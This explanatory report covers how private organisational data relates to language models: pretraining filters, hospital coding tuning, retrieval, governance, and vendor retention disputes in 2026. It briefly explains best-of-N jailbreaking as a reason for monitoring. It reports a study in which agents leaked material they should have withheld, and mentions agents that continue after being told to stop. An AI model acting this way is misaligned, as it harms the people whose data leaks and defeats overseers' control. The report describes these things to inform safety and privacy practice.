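# Private Organisational Data and Language Models: What Models Have Not Seen and What Data Rules Allow Them to Be Tuned On

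## What models learn from and what organisations keep to themselves

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it publicly available, such as web pages, published code, books and scientific papers. Organisations also keep many internal records that outsiders never see, which are called organisational data. These include a company's email, customer database and product source code, a hospital's case notes, and a ministry's files that only cleared staff may open.

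What do models lose by not having seen organisational data? And what is an organisation allowed to do about it, when privacy law, duties of confidence, contracts and security rules all limit the use of that data for training?

### A hospital group and its discharge letters

When a patient goes home from hospital, a doctor writes a discharge letter that sets out the diagnosis and treatment. Specialist clinical coders then translate the case notes into standard codes, which are used, among other things, to calculate how much the hospital is paid for the care. *Coded variables in NHS England datasets*, from UK LLC, a British service that links health records for research, describes the practice in England. Diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains.

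A group of hospitals might want a model to propose codes for a human coder to check, because coding is slow and draws on thousands of codes. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the average time for coding one inpatient record in Taiwan at 22 minutes. The 125,820 discharge summaries collected for the study from a single hospital contained 11,991 different codes.

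### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are common strings of characters. *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) guidance for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of "tokenization", which becomes "token" and "ization". At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then very slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next would have been a little more probable. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, and the finished model runs without the text.

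Pretraining corpora draw on web crawls, books, code and social media, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), and developers usually do not publish the composition in detail. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, having released all the training data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a mix of crawled web text, code and academic PDFs. That mix would not normally include a letter stored on a hospital's internal server. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models, although the EDPS also describes the training text as coming mostly from scraped public sources.

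Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It adjusts the model's weights in the same way as pretraining. Developers do much of this themselves after pretraining, to make a model that predicts web text follow instructions, and they call that stage post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes post-training data as often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus and usually narrower in topic. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens (23.7 terabytes) of pretraining data and 45 billion tokens (180 gigabytes) of post-training data.

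A hospital's own tuning set is much smaller again. Dai and colleagues set aside 100,656 summaries for training and cut the longest ones down to 2,048 tokens. That makes 206 million tokens at the very most, about one part in 29,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining text. (Some methods leave the original weights alone and train only a small added set, an adapter.)

The hospital group could also skip training and paste a letter into the model's input with an instruction to list the right ICD codes. This is zero-shot use, in which the model does a task with no worked examples and no training on that task. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works with Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines.

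Their score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's codes that are right) with recall (the share of the right codes that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a letter calls for four codes and the model lists five, two of them correct, then precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.44. Llama 3 70B scored 0.18 on exact diagnosis codes zero-shot and 0.70 after fine-tuning.

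To keep patient data out of training, Cook and colleagues had a language model write artificial notes, and they tested on held-out notes from the same process. Part of the gain in the second number may therefore come from learning patterns specific to those artificial notes. Dai and colleagues tuned BioMistral, a medical model with seven billion weights, on real, anonymised letters. It reached an F1 of 0.78 at the hospital that supplied the training letters, and its performance held up at a second hospital without retraining. In a 13-week trial with ten certified coders, help from tuned models cut coding time without loss of accuracy.

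A model can also be given a few worked examples in its input, a middle course between instructions alone and fine-tuning. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compares all three approaches on a related task, writing discharge notes from a Swiss hospital's records. A fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B did best, beating larger models given only instructions or four examples, though the physicians who rated the notes agreed little with one another.

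### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the context

Run-time context is whatever someone places in a model's input when using it. It shapes the answer but does not change the weights. For the hospital group, useful context might be its coding manual and a few old letters with the codes that its coders approved. To save people from picking these out by hand for each new letter, software selects them by a method called retrieval. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) calls retrieval the standard way to supply a model with information that its training did not include.

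The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Datenschutzrechtliche Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, describes the steps. Software cuts the documents into passages in advance. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. A database stores the vectors with their passages. When a new letter arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software then finds the stored passages with the nearest vectors and adds them to the input, and the language model answers from this longer input.

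The hospital group can put its knowledge into the model's weights by tuning, into the context by retrieval, or both. The choice matters a great deal for data rules, because deleting a record or restricting who sees it works differently in the weights than in the context.

Suppose the group must erase one patient's letters. If the letters are in the retrieval database, staff can delete the entries, and later searches will not find them. If the group has tuned a model on the letters, there is no entry to delete. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that training spreads what it stores across many weights that also serve other purposes, so altering one item can disturb unrelated ones. Methods for editing knowledge out of the weights exist, but according to *ICCU* (2026), too often they suppress the behaviour and leave the knowledge in place, so a little further training restores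 the behaviour.

*Co-LMLM* (2026) tests a model designed to look facts up in an external memory. On a standard test of forgetting, deleting the relevant memory entries preserved the model's general ability, and on the deleted material a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never had it. A method that edits the weights lost some general ability. The external-memory design is unusual, though. An ordinary language model with a retrieval database attached still contains everything that its own training put into the weights, and the Datenschutzkonferenz says explicitly that retrieval does nothing to solve the deletion problem in the weights.

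The EDPS holds that a controller, the body that decides why and how personal data is processed, need not erase a model built with a person's data unless the model itself contains the data or allows someone to infer it. Whether the hospital group must erase its tuned model may therefore depend on how much of a given letter the model retains.

Access is also easier to control in a document store than in a model. A coder at one hospital may have no legitimate reason to read psychiatric letters from another. In a document store, administrators can give each user a role and limit searches to what that role may see. The Datenschutzkonferenz points out that nobody can control which user can access which information inside a model. If the group tunes one model on all its letters, every user works with the same weights.

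Private data can still leak when a model sees it only in its context. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks with a user's files and tools) on simulated office tasks that required them to pass on some of the material they retrieved and hold back the rest. Depending on the model, the agents passed on material they should have held back in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and the agents that did the work better often did this more. The data was synthetic, so the rates do not transfer directly to a hospital. Still, even perfect access rights on a document store control only what an agent can retrieve for its user, not what it then writes in an email to somebody else.

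### What organisations hold, and what restricts it

Organisational data is spread across many systems. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark that imitates nine workplace products, including Slack (chat), Gmail, Google Drive (files), HubSpot (customer records), GitHub (code), Jira (task tickets) and Confluence (an internal wiki). They had to generate its 500,000 documents artificially because no widely adopted dataset realistically represented company-internal knowledge.

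Four kinds of restriction apply. Privacy law governs personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A duty of confidence falls on people who receive information in trust, such as doctors, lawyers and bankers. A contract binds the parties who signed it, and a security rule limits material to people with clearance or a need to know.

| Kind of data | In the hospital group | What mainly restricts it |
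|---|---|---|
| Email and chat | Messages among ward staff | Privacy law, since nearly every message identifies somebody |
| Databases | Staff rosters; a drug database from a publisher | Privacy law for rows about people, contract for data under licence |
| Source code | Programs that connect the group's systems | Contract: licences on borrowed code, agreements with outside programmers |
| Customer records | Accounts of private clients | Privacy law |
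| Patient records | Discharge letters | Duty of confidence, with privacy law on top |
| Contracts | Prices agreed with suppliers | Contract: the confidentiality clauses in the documents themselves |
| Classified files | Government plans for a wartime emergency | Security rule |

The table lists only the main restriction, but a single email thread can easily contain both a supplier's prices and a patient's name. The important practical question is who can lift the restriction. A company may waive secrecy over code its own staff wrote, and could start tuning on it as soon as its security team agreed. It cannot waive a supplier's confidentiality clause on the supplier's behalf, let alone a patient's confidentiality or a government's classification.

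Human coders who work from discharge letters already have a duty of confidence. The coding policy of The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2024), an English hospital trust, requires strict patient confidentiality under the Caldicott guidelines, the health service's rules for information that identifies patients. If a model takes over part of the coding, the same duty applies to that work, and someone in the hospital is already accountable for it.

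### Who decides, and at what point

Data governance consists of the laws, contracts and internal rules that determine who may use which data for what purpose, together with the people who apply them. The GSA's *Data governance and management*, part of a US government guide to AI, defines it more briefly as the exercise of authority and control over data assets.

The British government's guidance for public bodies, *Data ownership model* (2026), gives a fairly full list of the roles involved in managing data, and private firms use similar titles. The data owner is a senior person accountable for a particular body of data, including who has access to it, how long the organisation keeps it and whether its use respects the licences. Data stewards handle the daily questions, and data custodians run the systems and apply the access rules. The data protection officer, whom firms often call the privacy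 officer, monitors compliance with privacy law and advises on it, independently of the people who want to use the data. A chief information security officer advises the board on security. Advice from either officer can be hard to overrule, but the data owner makes the decision about the data.

A hospital group may have several data owners. When an organisation merges data from different sources into a new dataset, the guidance requires each source's owner to agree to the conditions. A tuning set that pools letters from five hospitals could therefore need five agreements before training starts.

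These people can act on a model at four points.

The hospitals wrote the letters to treat patients. Under the rule of purpose limitation, personal data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, so someone must decide whether training a coding model is compatible with treating patients.

An institution training a model has to decide which letters to train it on and whose machines to use. According to the EDPS, an institution that hires a firm to develop its model remains the controller. The firm is a processor, acting on the institution's behalf under a data processing agreement.

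After tuning, the group stores a copy of the letters in the training set and a file of new weights. A retention schedule that deletes letters after a fixed number of years also deletes this copy, but it does not change the weights.

Data governance applies even when an organisation only uses a model and doesn't train it. In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, researchers at two American sites used models to identify symptoms in emergency department notes. Ethics boards at both institutions reviewed the plan, and the sites did not share notes with each other. The researchers ran open-weight models on the premises. They used OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's Azure cloud, under a business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires before an outside firm may handle patient data.

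The EDPS notes that some systems are also retrained on what users type. Every letter the hospital's coders paste in, and every code they correct, could become training data for the next version of the model unless someone with the authority to forbid it has done so.

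## Where internal records drop out of pretraining

Most internal records are missing from pretraining data because web crawlers never collect them, not because developers filter them out. Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that fetch a page, gather its links and fetch those pages in turn. A crawler gets only what a server sends to an anonymous visitor, and a hospital's records system sends no records without a login. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the company's crawler, GPTBot, as not designed to get round paywalls or open password-protected content.

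The later steps matter for internal records that have become public through a leak, a court case or a careless upload, and for whatever organisations publish on purpose. Olmo 3 is a good example of these steps because Ettinger and colleagues counted the documents left after nearly every one, though they give token counts only at the end.

### From crawl to training mix

Web pages make up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. They come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives public web pages and shares them for free. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 of its crawls, dating from mid-2013 to late 2024, and removed the page code to leave plain text.

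| Step | Web documents left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion | not given |
| Filtering by address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.7 billion | not given |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | not given |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | not given |
| Cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 8.14 trillion |
| Selecting by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | 4.51 trillion |

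Length rules removed the very short and very long documents, which made up 40% of the total. Rules against pages with too many symbols or too few letters removed another 22%, and rules against repetitive text removed 12.5%. A language classifier then removed non-English text, which was only 2.4% of the original pool, probably because the earlier rules had already removed so much.

The developers wrote these rules to catch web junk, but many office documents would fail them too. A two-line email is too short, and a database export is mostly digits and separators. (This follows from the wording of the rules. Ettinger and colleagues report no test on office documents.)

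Deduplication came next. The software computed a fingerprint of each document's text and kept one document per fingerprint, which removed 67% of what was left. To confirm near-copies, it treated most documents as sets of three-token sequences and compared the sets by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity J of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The procedure aimed to catch pairs with J above about 0.8, and it kept the most recently crawled version. Suppose a firm sends two customers the same contract with different names and prices. If each version has 1,000 distinct sequences and they share 950, then J = 950 / 1,050, or about 0.90, and the procedure would keep only the more recently crawled contract. A model trained on the result could learn the firm's template, but not how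 its prices vary from customer to customer.

A topic classifier then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, and a quality classifier ranked the pages within each. The quality classifier's examples of good text were mainly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. Project meeting minutes, written for people who already know the project, look little like either. In the example curve that Ettinger and colleagues show for one topic, the bottom 40% of the text is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. They chose the share of each topic by training many very small models on different mixes, and the best mixes were weighted heavily towards science and software.

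Only one of the filters targeted private documents. It was applied to Olmo 3's second-largest source, academic PDFs that the Allen Institute collected with its own crawler. Of the 238 million files collected, 156 million remained after text extraction and deduplication. The team then wanted to remove files with personal details, but a conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, so they considered whether a document of that type is meant for the public. One language model checked the first page of each file for sensitive details, a smaller one classified the type of document, and a set of rules combined the results, which removed 4.9% of the files. A further round dropped other PDFs, including those that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, and left 108 million.

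Their account of the web pages includes no such step. Other developers do filter web text for personal details. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on an open model from Switzerland, lists removing personally identifiable information as part of the model's text pipeline.

Even if the hospital group offered its letters to the Allen Institute, the letters would be unlikely to go into pretraining, because Ettinger and colleagues considered only sources that could supply enough tokens to affect the model at that scale. The smallest source in their pool, Wikipedia combined with Wikibooks, has 3.69 billion tokens, while the training letters in the Taiwanese study by Dai and colleagues came to at most 206 million. The Olmo team reserves small but valuable sources for a later stage of training.

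### Websites that turn crawlers away

A website's owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages, but a crawler's operator can ignore it. Many owners began to use it to restrict AI developers' crawlers in 2023. Between April 2023 and April 2024, new robots.txt restrictions covered roughly 5% of the tokens in three widely used corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), and about a quarter of the tokens from the most important sites.

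The restrictions have kept spreading since then, though unevenly. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the sites it examined blocked Common Crawl's crawler, while 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. The share blocking GPTBot has risen since OpenAI announced that crawler in summer 2023. Startups block crawlers much less often, presumably because they want AI systems to mention them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that only 18 of 569 startup websites (3.2%) blocked any crawler that collects training data.

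This affects manuals, help pages and product documentation, which are most of what a model could otherwise learn about a particular firm. Files behind a login are not affected.

Common Crawl follows robots.txt as it stands on the day of the crawl, so pages that it archived before an owner objected stay in the archive. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl, and lost 8% of the tokens. The Apertus developers routinely apply current opt-outs to earlier crawls and drop the older copies of a page. According to *Apertus* (2025), English text lost more tokens this way than text in other languages.

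Developers disagree about how much the loss matters. At least one AI vendor at a workshop thought there were "plenty of tokens available" even if many sites opt out, according to the workshop's report, released by the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards.

### Purchased data and what developers must disclose

Developers can also sign contracts for text that crawlers cannot reach. Olmo 3 used no such text, since all six of its pretraining sources are public. Commercial developers do use it, and EU law now requires them to disclose some information about it.

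The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), approved in July 2025. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August.

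OpenAI's seven-page summary for GPT-6 Astra reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, the top band on the form, and names Common Crawl as a source. OpenAI also used private datasets from third parties, which providers have to name only if they are already publicly known. It entered "N/A" for the names and described the data as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". Its partnerships with publishers and others may include access to unpublished archives. It also trained on some conversations from individual users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, where their settings allowed it, and worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work.

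A hospital group could learn very little from this about whether its letters were in the training data. To protect trade secrets, the Commission's template requires less detail on some sources, so a data broker's collection can go unnamed. Providers are supposed to list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled (smaller firms list fewer), but OpenAI lists only types of site, including document-hosting and sharing services, where a careless upload might well end up.

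Most other large commercial developers disclose about as little. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, had found 80 summaries by early December 2026 and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the summaries from Anthropic and Meta scored about the same. Some smaller developers did far better. Pleias got an A+ for both on one summary, and the Apertus project got an A and an A+. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) complains that most providers name Common Crawl but not which of its crawls they used, so nobody can look up which pages went in. The Olmo 3 figures help explain this complaint.

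### How much text is private

Most of the world's text may well be private, but the published numbers are weak. Educating Silicon's blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts private source code at 20 trillion tokens and public code at 0.78 trillion, a ratio of about 26 to 1. The figure for private code is one author's best guess.

*Will we run out of data*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, estimates that there are about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the guess about private code had the same relative uncertainty, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 trillion to 67 trillion tokens. The guess is surely more uncertain than that, because anybody can sample public text but outsiders cannot sample private code.

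A bottom-up estimate does not help much. If ten thousand hospitals each held as many letters as Dai and colleagues used for training, the total would be at most about 2 trillion tokens, or a third of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. But the ten thousand is only illustrative, and letters are only one kind of hospital document.

Raw volume also overstates how much text training could use. Fewer than 4% of the web documents in Olmo 3's crawls survived filtering and deduplication. Private text may shrink as much, because email replies quote earlier messages and shared drives accumulate old versions of the same file.

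### What models have partly seen

A model can be partly familiar with an organisation's kind of data. For example, ICD codes are public and medical journals publish case reports, so a model can know what a diagnosis code means and how doctors write. But it has had no chance to learn a hospital group's own abbreviations or the house rules in its coding manual.

Office email is scarcer, but some of it is public. After the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, US regulators released about half a million messages from around 150 of its staff. The Pile, an open training corpus from 2020, includes them, so models trained on it have been exposed to real workplace email, though from a single company more than twenty years ago.

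Contracts are better represented because companies listed in the United States must attach their most important ones to the annual reports they file with the securities regulator. The companies may black out some sensitive terms, so a model can learn the language of a supply agreement from these filings while learning little about prices.

Source code sometimes leaks, as happened to the video-streaming service Twitch in 2021. Leaked code enters a model's training data only if it meets the corpus builders' rules. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the code used for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, came from GitHub repositories with permissive licences. Stolen code has no such licence unless the uploader attached a false one.

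Pretraining data is least likely to cover codes and conventions that a firm has never written down for outsiders. Suppose a factory's maintenance system uses "4417" for a jammed valve on one production line. If no manual, filing or leak explains the code, a model can only guess its meaning from the words around it.

### Why absence is hard to prove

If a model reproduces word for word a long, distinctive passage that was not in its input, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. Failure to reproduce a passage does not show that it was absent, because models do not memorise most of their training text.

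Researchers can search open corpora directly. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) did this with a public index of the Pile (383 billion tokens) and of a version of Dolma (2.6 trillion). The index matches exact strings, so the search had to cover upper and lower case and two kinds of apostrophe separately. A hospital searching for a sentence from a leaked letter could miss a copy with one altered character. The indexed Dolma was also a stand-in for OLMo 2's actual training mixture.

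Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models, so they rely on statistical tests of whether a model was trained on a given text. Researchers check these tests on models like OLMo 2, whose training data is known. The organisation itself often has better evidence, since it can check who opened a file and whether it was ever on a public server. For a discharge letter, that evidence is incomplete, because the patient and the family doctor usually have copies and the hospital has no log of where those went.

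## How company data does reach AI developers

Organisations also hand internal text to AI developers themselves, usually without thinking of it that way. When staff paste emails, code or case notes into a hosted model, they send that text to the machines of the model's developer or a cloud company. The account terms determine what the vendor may do with it. A company can also sell its records outright. In 2026, the bankrupt American carrier Spirit Airlines sold its staff's emails and chat messages to Google.

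### Retention, training and metadata

Suppose a coder in the hospital group pastes a discharge letter into a hosted model. If the vendor retains the letter, a copy stays on its servers for some time after the model answers. A thief could steal that copy or a court could demand it. The model's weights change only if the vendor trains on the letter. The vendor can also collect metadata, which is information about the use of the service, such as how many requests an account sent and when, without keeping any of the letter's text.

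People often conflate these practices in public debate. Under zero data retention, a vendor promises not to store inputs and outputs after answering. This also rules out most training, because the vendor has no text to train on later. But a vendor that never trains on customers' text can still store it, for example for 30 days to check for abuse. A vendor that deletes all text immediately can still learn something from the metadata.

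### Business accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both promise not to train on business customers' text unless the customer agrees. OpenAI has applied this rule since 1 March 2023 to its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends the rule to the versions of ChatGPT for businesses, schools and healthcare. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will.

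A company can let an AI developer train on its data by changing one setting. OpenAI invites API customers to share their inputs, outputs and fine-tuning data, which it may then use to train future models. An administrator who switched this on for the hospital group would share its tuning set along with its daily traffic. The data owner ought to make that decision, but the setting is in a software console where an administrator can change it.

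By default, OpenAI keeps API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days in logs used to detect abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which OpenAI grants case by case. It is not available for uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs or the vector stores used for retrieval, because these features cannot work without storing data. That data stays on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes it. So if the hospital group tuned a model through OpenAI's service, the training letters would stay there until the group deleted them. Whatever the agreement, OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

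Anthropic's version covers only the API and products that run on a company's API key, such as the coding tool Claude Code, and Anthropic still keeps the results of its automatic checks for misuse.

Metadata falls outside most of these promises. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, usage statistics, billing records and support requests, and says that it contains no customer content. But system data also includes structured output schemas, which customers write to specify the fields that a model's answer must fill. The hospital group's schema might list the fields of its coding system, though that would reveal much less than a letter would.

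The vendors' public statements about metadata are hard to reconcile. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, OpenAI says it collects metadata only "to better understand how our services are used", while Anthropic says its metadata is aggregated and anonymised and is not used for training. But OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company uses some metadata to improve its models, including the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温*, a Chinese account of reporting by the news site The Information. Chen's remark and the no-training promise can both be true if the metadata contains no customer text, but customers cannot check where OpenAI draws that line.

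If thousands of hospital users rephrase similar requests after bad answers, a vendor could learn from that pattern alone that its model codes rare diagnoses badly, and pay experts to write training examples. The next model would then be better at the hospital's work, and at its competitors' work, even though the hospital's letters never left its control. This example is hypothetical, and neither vendor has described doing it. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many data security experts suspect vendors do something like this, and that some executives fear vendors will build products that compete with their own customers.

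### Personal accounts at work

The business terms protect only text that goes through a business account. If the coder finds the hospital's approved tool slow and pastes the letter into a personal ChatGPT account instead, OpenAI may train on it. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, this applies to conversations in a personal workspace on the Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user switches training off. Switching it off affects only new conversations, so a letter pasted last month remains available for training. OpenAI lists conversations from individual users among the training material for GPT-6 Astra.

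According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic asks users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions. If its systems flag a conversation for safety review, Anthropic may also use it to train the models that detect misuse. A programmer who uses Claude Code on an employer's source code while signed in with a personal plan sends that code to Anthropic under these terms.

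Whichever vendor it is, the coder who accepts the terms is not the data owner and has no authority over the data. The hospital's contract with the vendor does not apply to the coder's own account, and the hospital cannot see how the coder has set it up. Under these terms, company text can reach AI developers, but an employer has little means of finding out how much of its text has done so.

| Account | May the vendor train on the text? | How long does it keep the text? |
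|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | In the user's history; up to 30 days for temporary chats |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | If the user allows it, or for safety models if flagged | Anthropic stores the chats |
| OpenAI API, default | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; until deletion for some features |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | Only if the customer opts in | Not at all, apart from flagged images and excluded features |
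| Anthropic API, zero data retention | Only with permission | Not at all, except for legal reasons or to combat misuse |
| Claude Fable models, standard business terms | Only with permission | At least 30 days |

### The 2026 dispute over retention

The last row of the table comes from a rule that Anthropic introduced on 9 June 2026 with its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Until then, a business with a zero-retention agreement could use any Claude model under it. For the two new models, Anthropic required all prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers had to turn on retention in each workspace where they wanted to use these models, though their other workspaces kept the old terms.

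Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the safety reason for retaining data. Some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through, and a filter that judges each request separately has hundreds of chances to fail. Espionage and extortion campaigns can spread over many sessions that each look harmless. An attacker may also be using credentials stolen from an honest company, which would presumably want to know.

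By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers may read conversations that the automated systems flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each reading. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026).

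Many customers objected anyway. Forlini quotes a consultant who works closely with Anthropic and who described an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. The most detailed account of what they did is The Information's report of 14 September, which 李 summarises:

- Nvidia, the chip maker, limited Fable to less sensitive work such as open-source software and used its own Nemotron models for tasks like monitoring its supply chain.
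- Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and companies, stopped offering Fable through its platform and demanded a zero-retention promise that Anthropic could not later revoke.
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, barred staff from using Fable on work involving its proprietary cybersecurity software.
- A large American utility dropped a planned test of Fable on core power infrastructure after Anthropic refused an irrevocable promise. It went on using Anthropic's products for finance and personnel work.

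The drugmaker Novo Nordisk lets staff use Claude on public and general material but forbids them to enter proprietary data. Northrop Grumman, a defence company, has long run open models on servers with no internet connection, a practice that predates the dispute. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI systems, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this would have exposed its private questions.

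Part of this account relies on unnamed sources, and some of the loudest critics were selling an alternative. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in July that companies pay for AI and also reveal their knowledge by using it. By September Microsoft was pitching at least one large customer an AI system that would run entirely on private servers, for several million dollars over a number of years. Nadella may still be right about the knowledge, but most of the reported restrictions are narrower than the critics' speeches suggest. The utility and Nvidia kept Fable out of their most valuable systems but continued to use Anthropic's models elsewhere, which suggests they were worried about particular records and did not distrust Anthropic in general.

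In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its strongest models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It shared Anthropic's concern about patterns across requests, and added the case of an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Under the new system, the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, where OpenAI's software scans it. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

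Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Businesses still have to store the text for a period so that software can analyse it, but they can now keep it in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in late November. When it detects a threat, it writes the customer's security team a case file that contains no prompts or responses. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the stored conversations, and neither company trains models or classifiers on them.

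The need to compare requests over time is a reason for someone to store them, and both vendors now accept that the customer can do so. Anthropic had already warned in an August risk report that its rule would be unpopular and could hurt the business if rivals did not adopt it too. However, customer-held storage weakens one part of the safety system. A case file sent to a bank is useful when a thief has stolen the bank's credentials, but much less useful when the people running the account are the attackers. This may be one reason both vendors limit the arrangement to customers they have approved. OpenAI's design handles this case somewhat better, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can decide whether to act on it.

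The vendor's software has to decrypt text to scan it, so a promise that employees cannot see the text does not mean that the vendor's systems cannot read it. In 2025 the court in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data. It is unclear whether a court could order a vendor to hand over logs stored in a customer's cloud.

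Anthropic did not promise Palantir permanent zero retention on Fable either. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes an interim arrangement that lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new safeguards reach them. Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement. Palantir obtained GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI on zero-retention terms, but OpenAI also reserves the right to end them for a particular customer and model after written notice. It could then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs closed to human reviewers. If it thought this reasonably necessary to prevent severe harm, it could instead keep any content that its classifiers flagged and let staff read it. A hospital group whose privacy assessment depends on zero retention would therefore need a plan for when notice arrives. It could, for example, run a model on its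 own machines, where no vendor holds the text.

### Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' messages

Spirit Airlines shut down in May 2026 after failing to recover from its second bankruptcy, and its lawyers began selling its remaining assets. Google won the auction for its internal data with a $10 million bid. According to *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026), published in August, the archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, along with calendars, spreadsheets, personnel information, project files, financial databases, audits and presentations. The deal excluded passenger profiles and frequent-flyer records. Google said it wanted the data to improve its products and AI models.

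An investment banker working for Spirit told the court that the data contained no personally identifiable information. That could only be true of the archive after processing, since raw office email is full of names. Google said a third party would scrub the data before Google received any of it.

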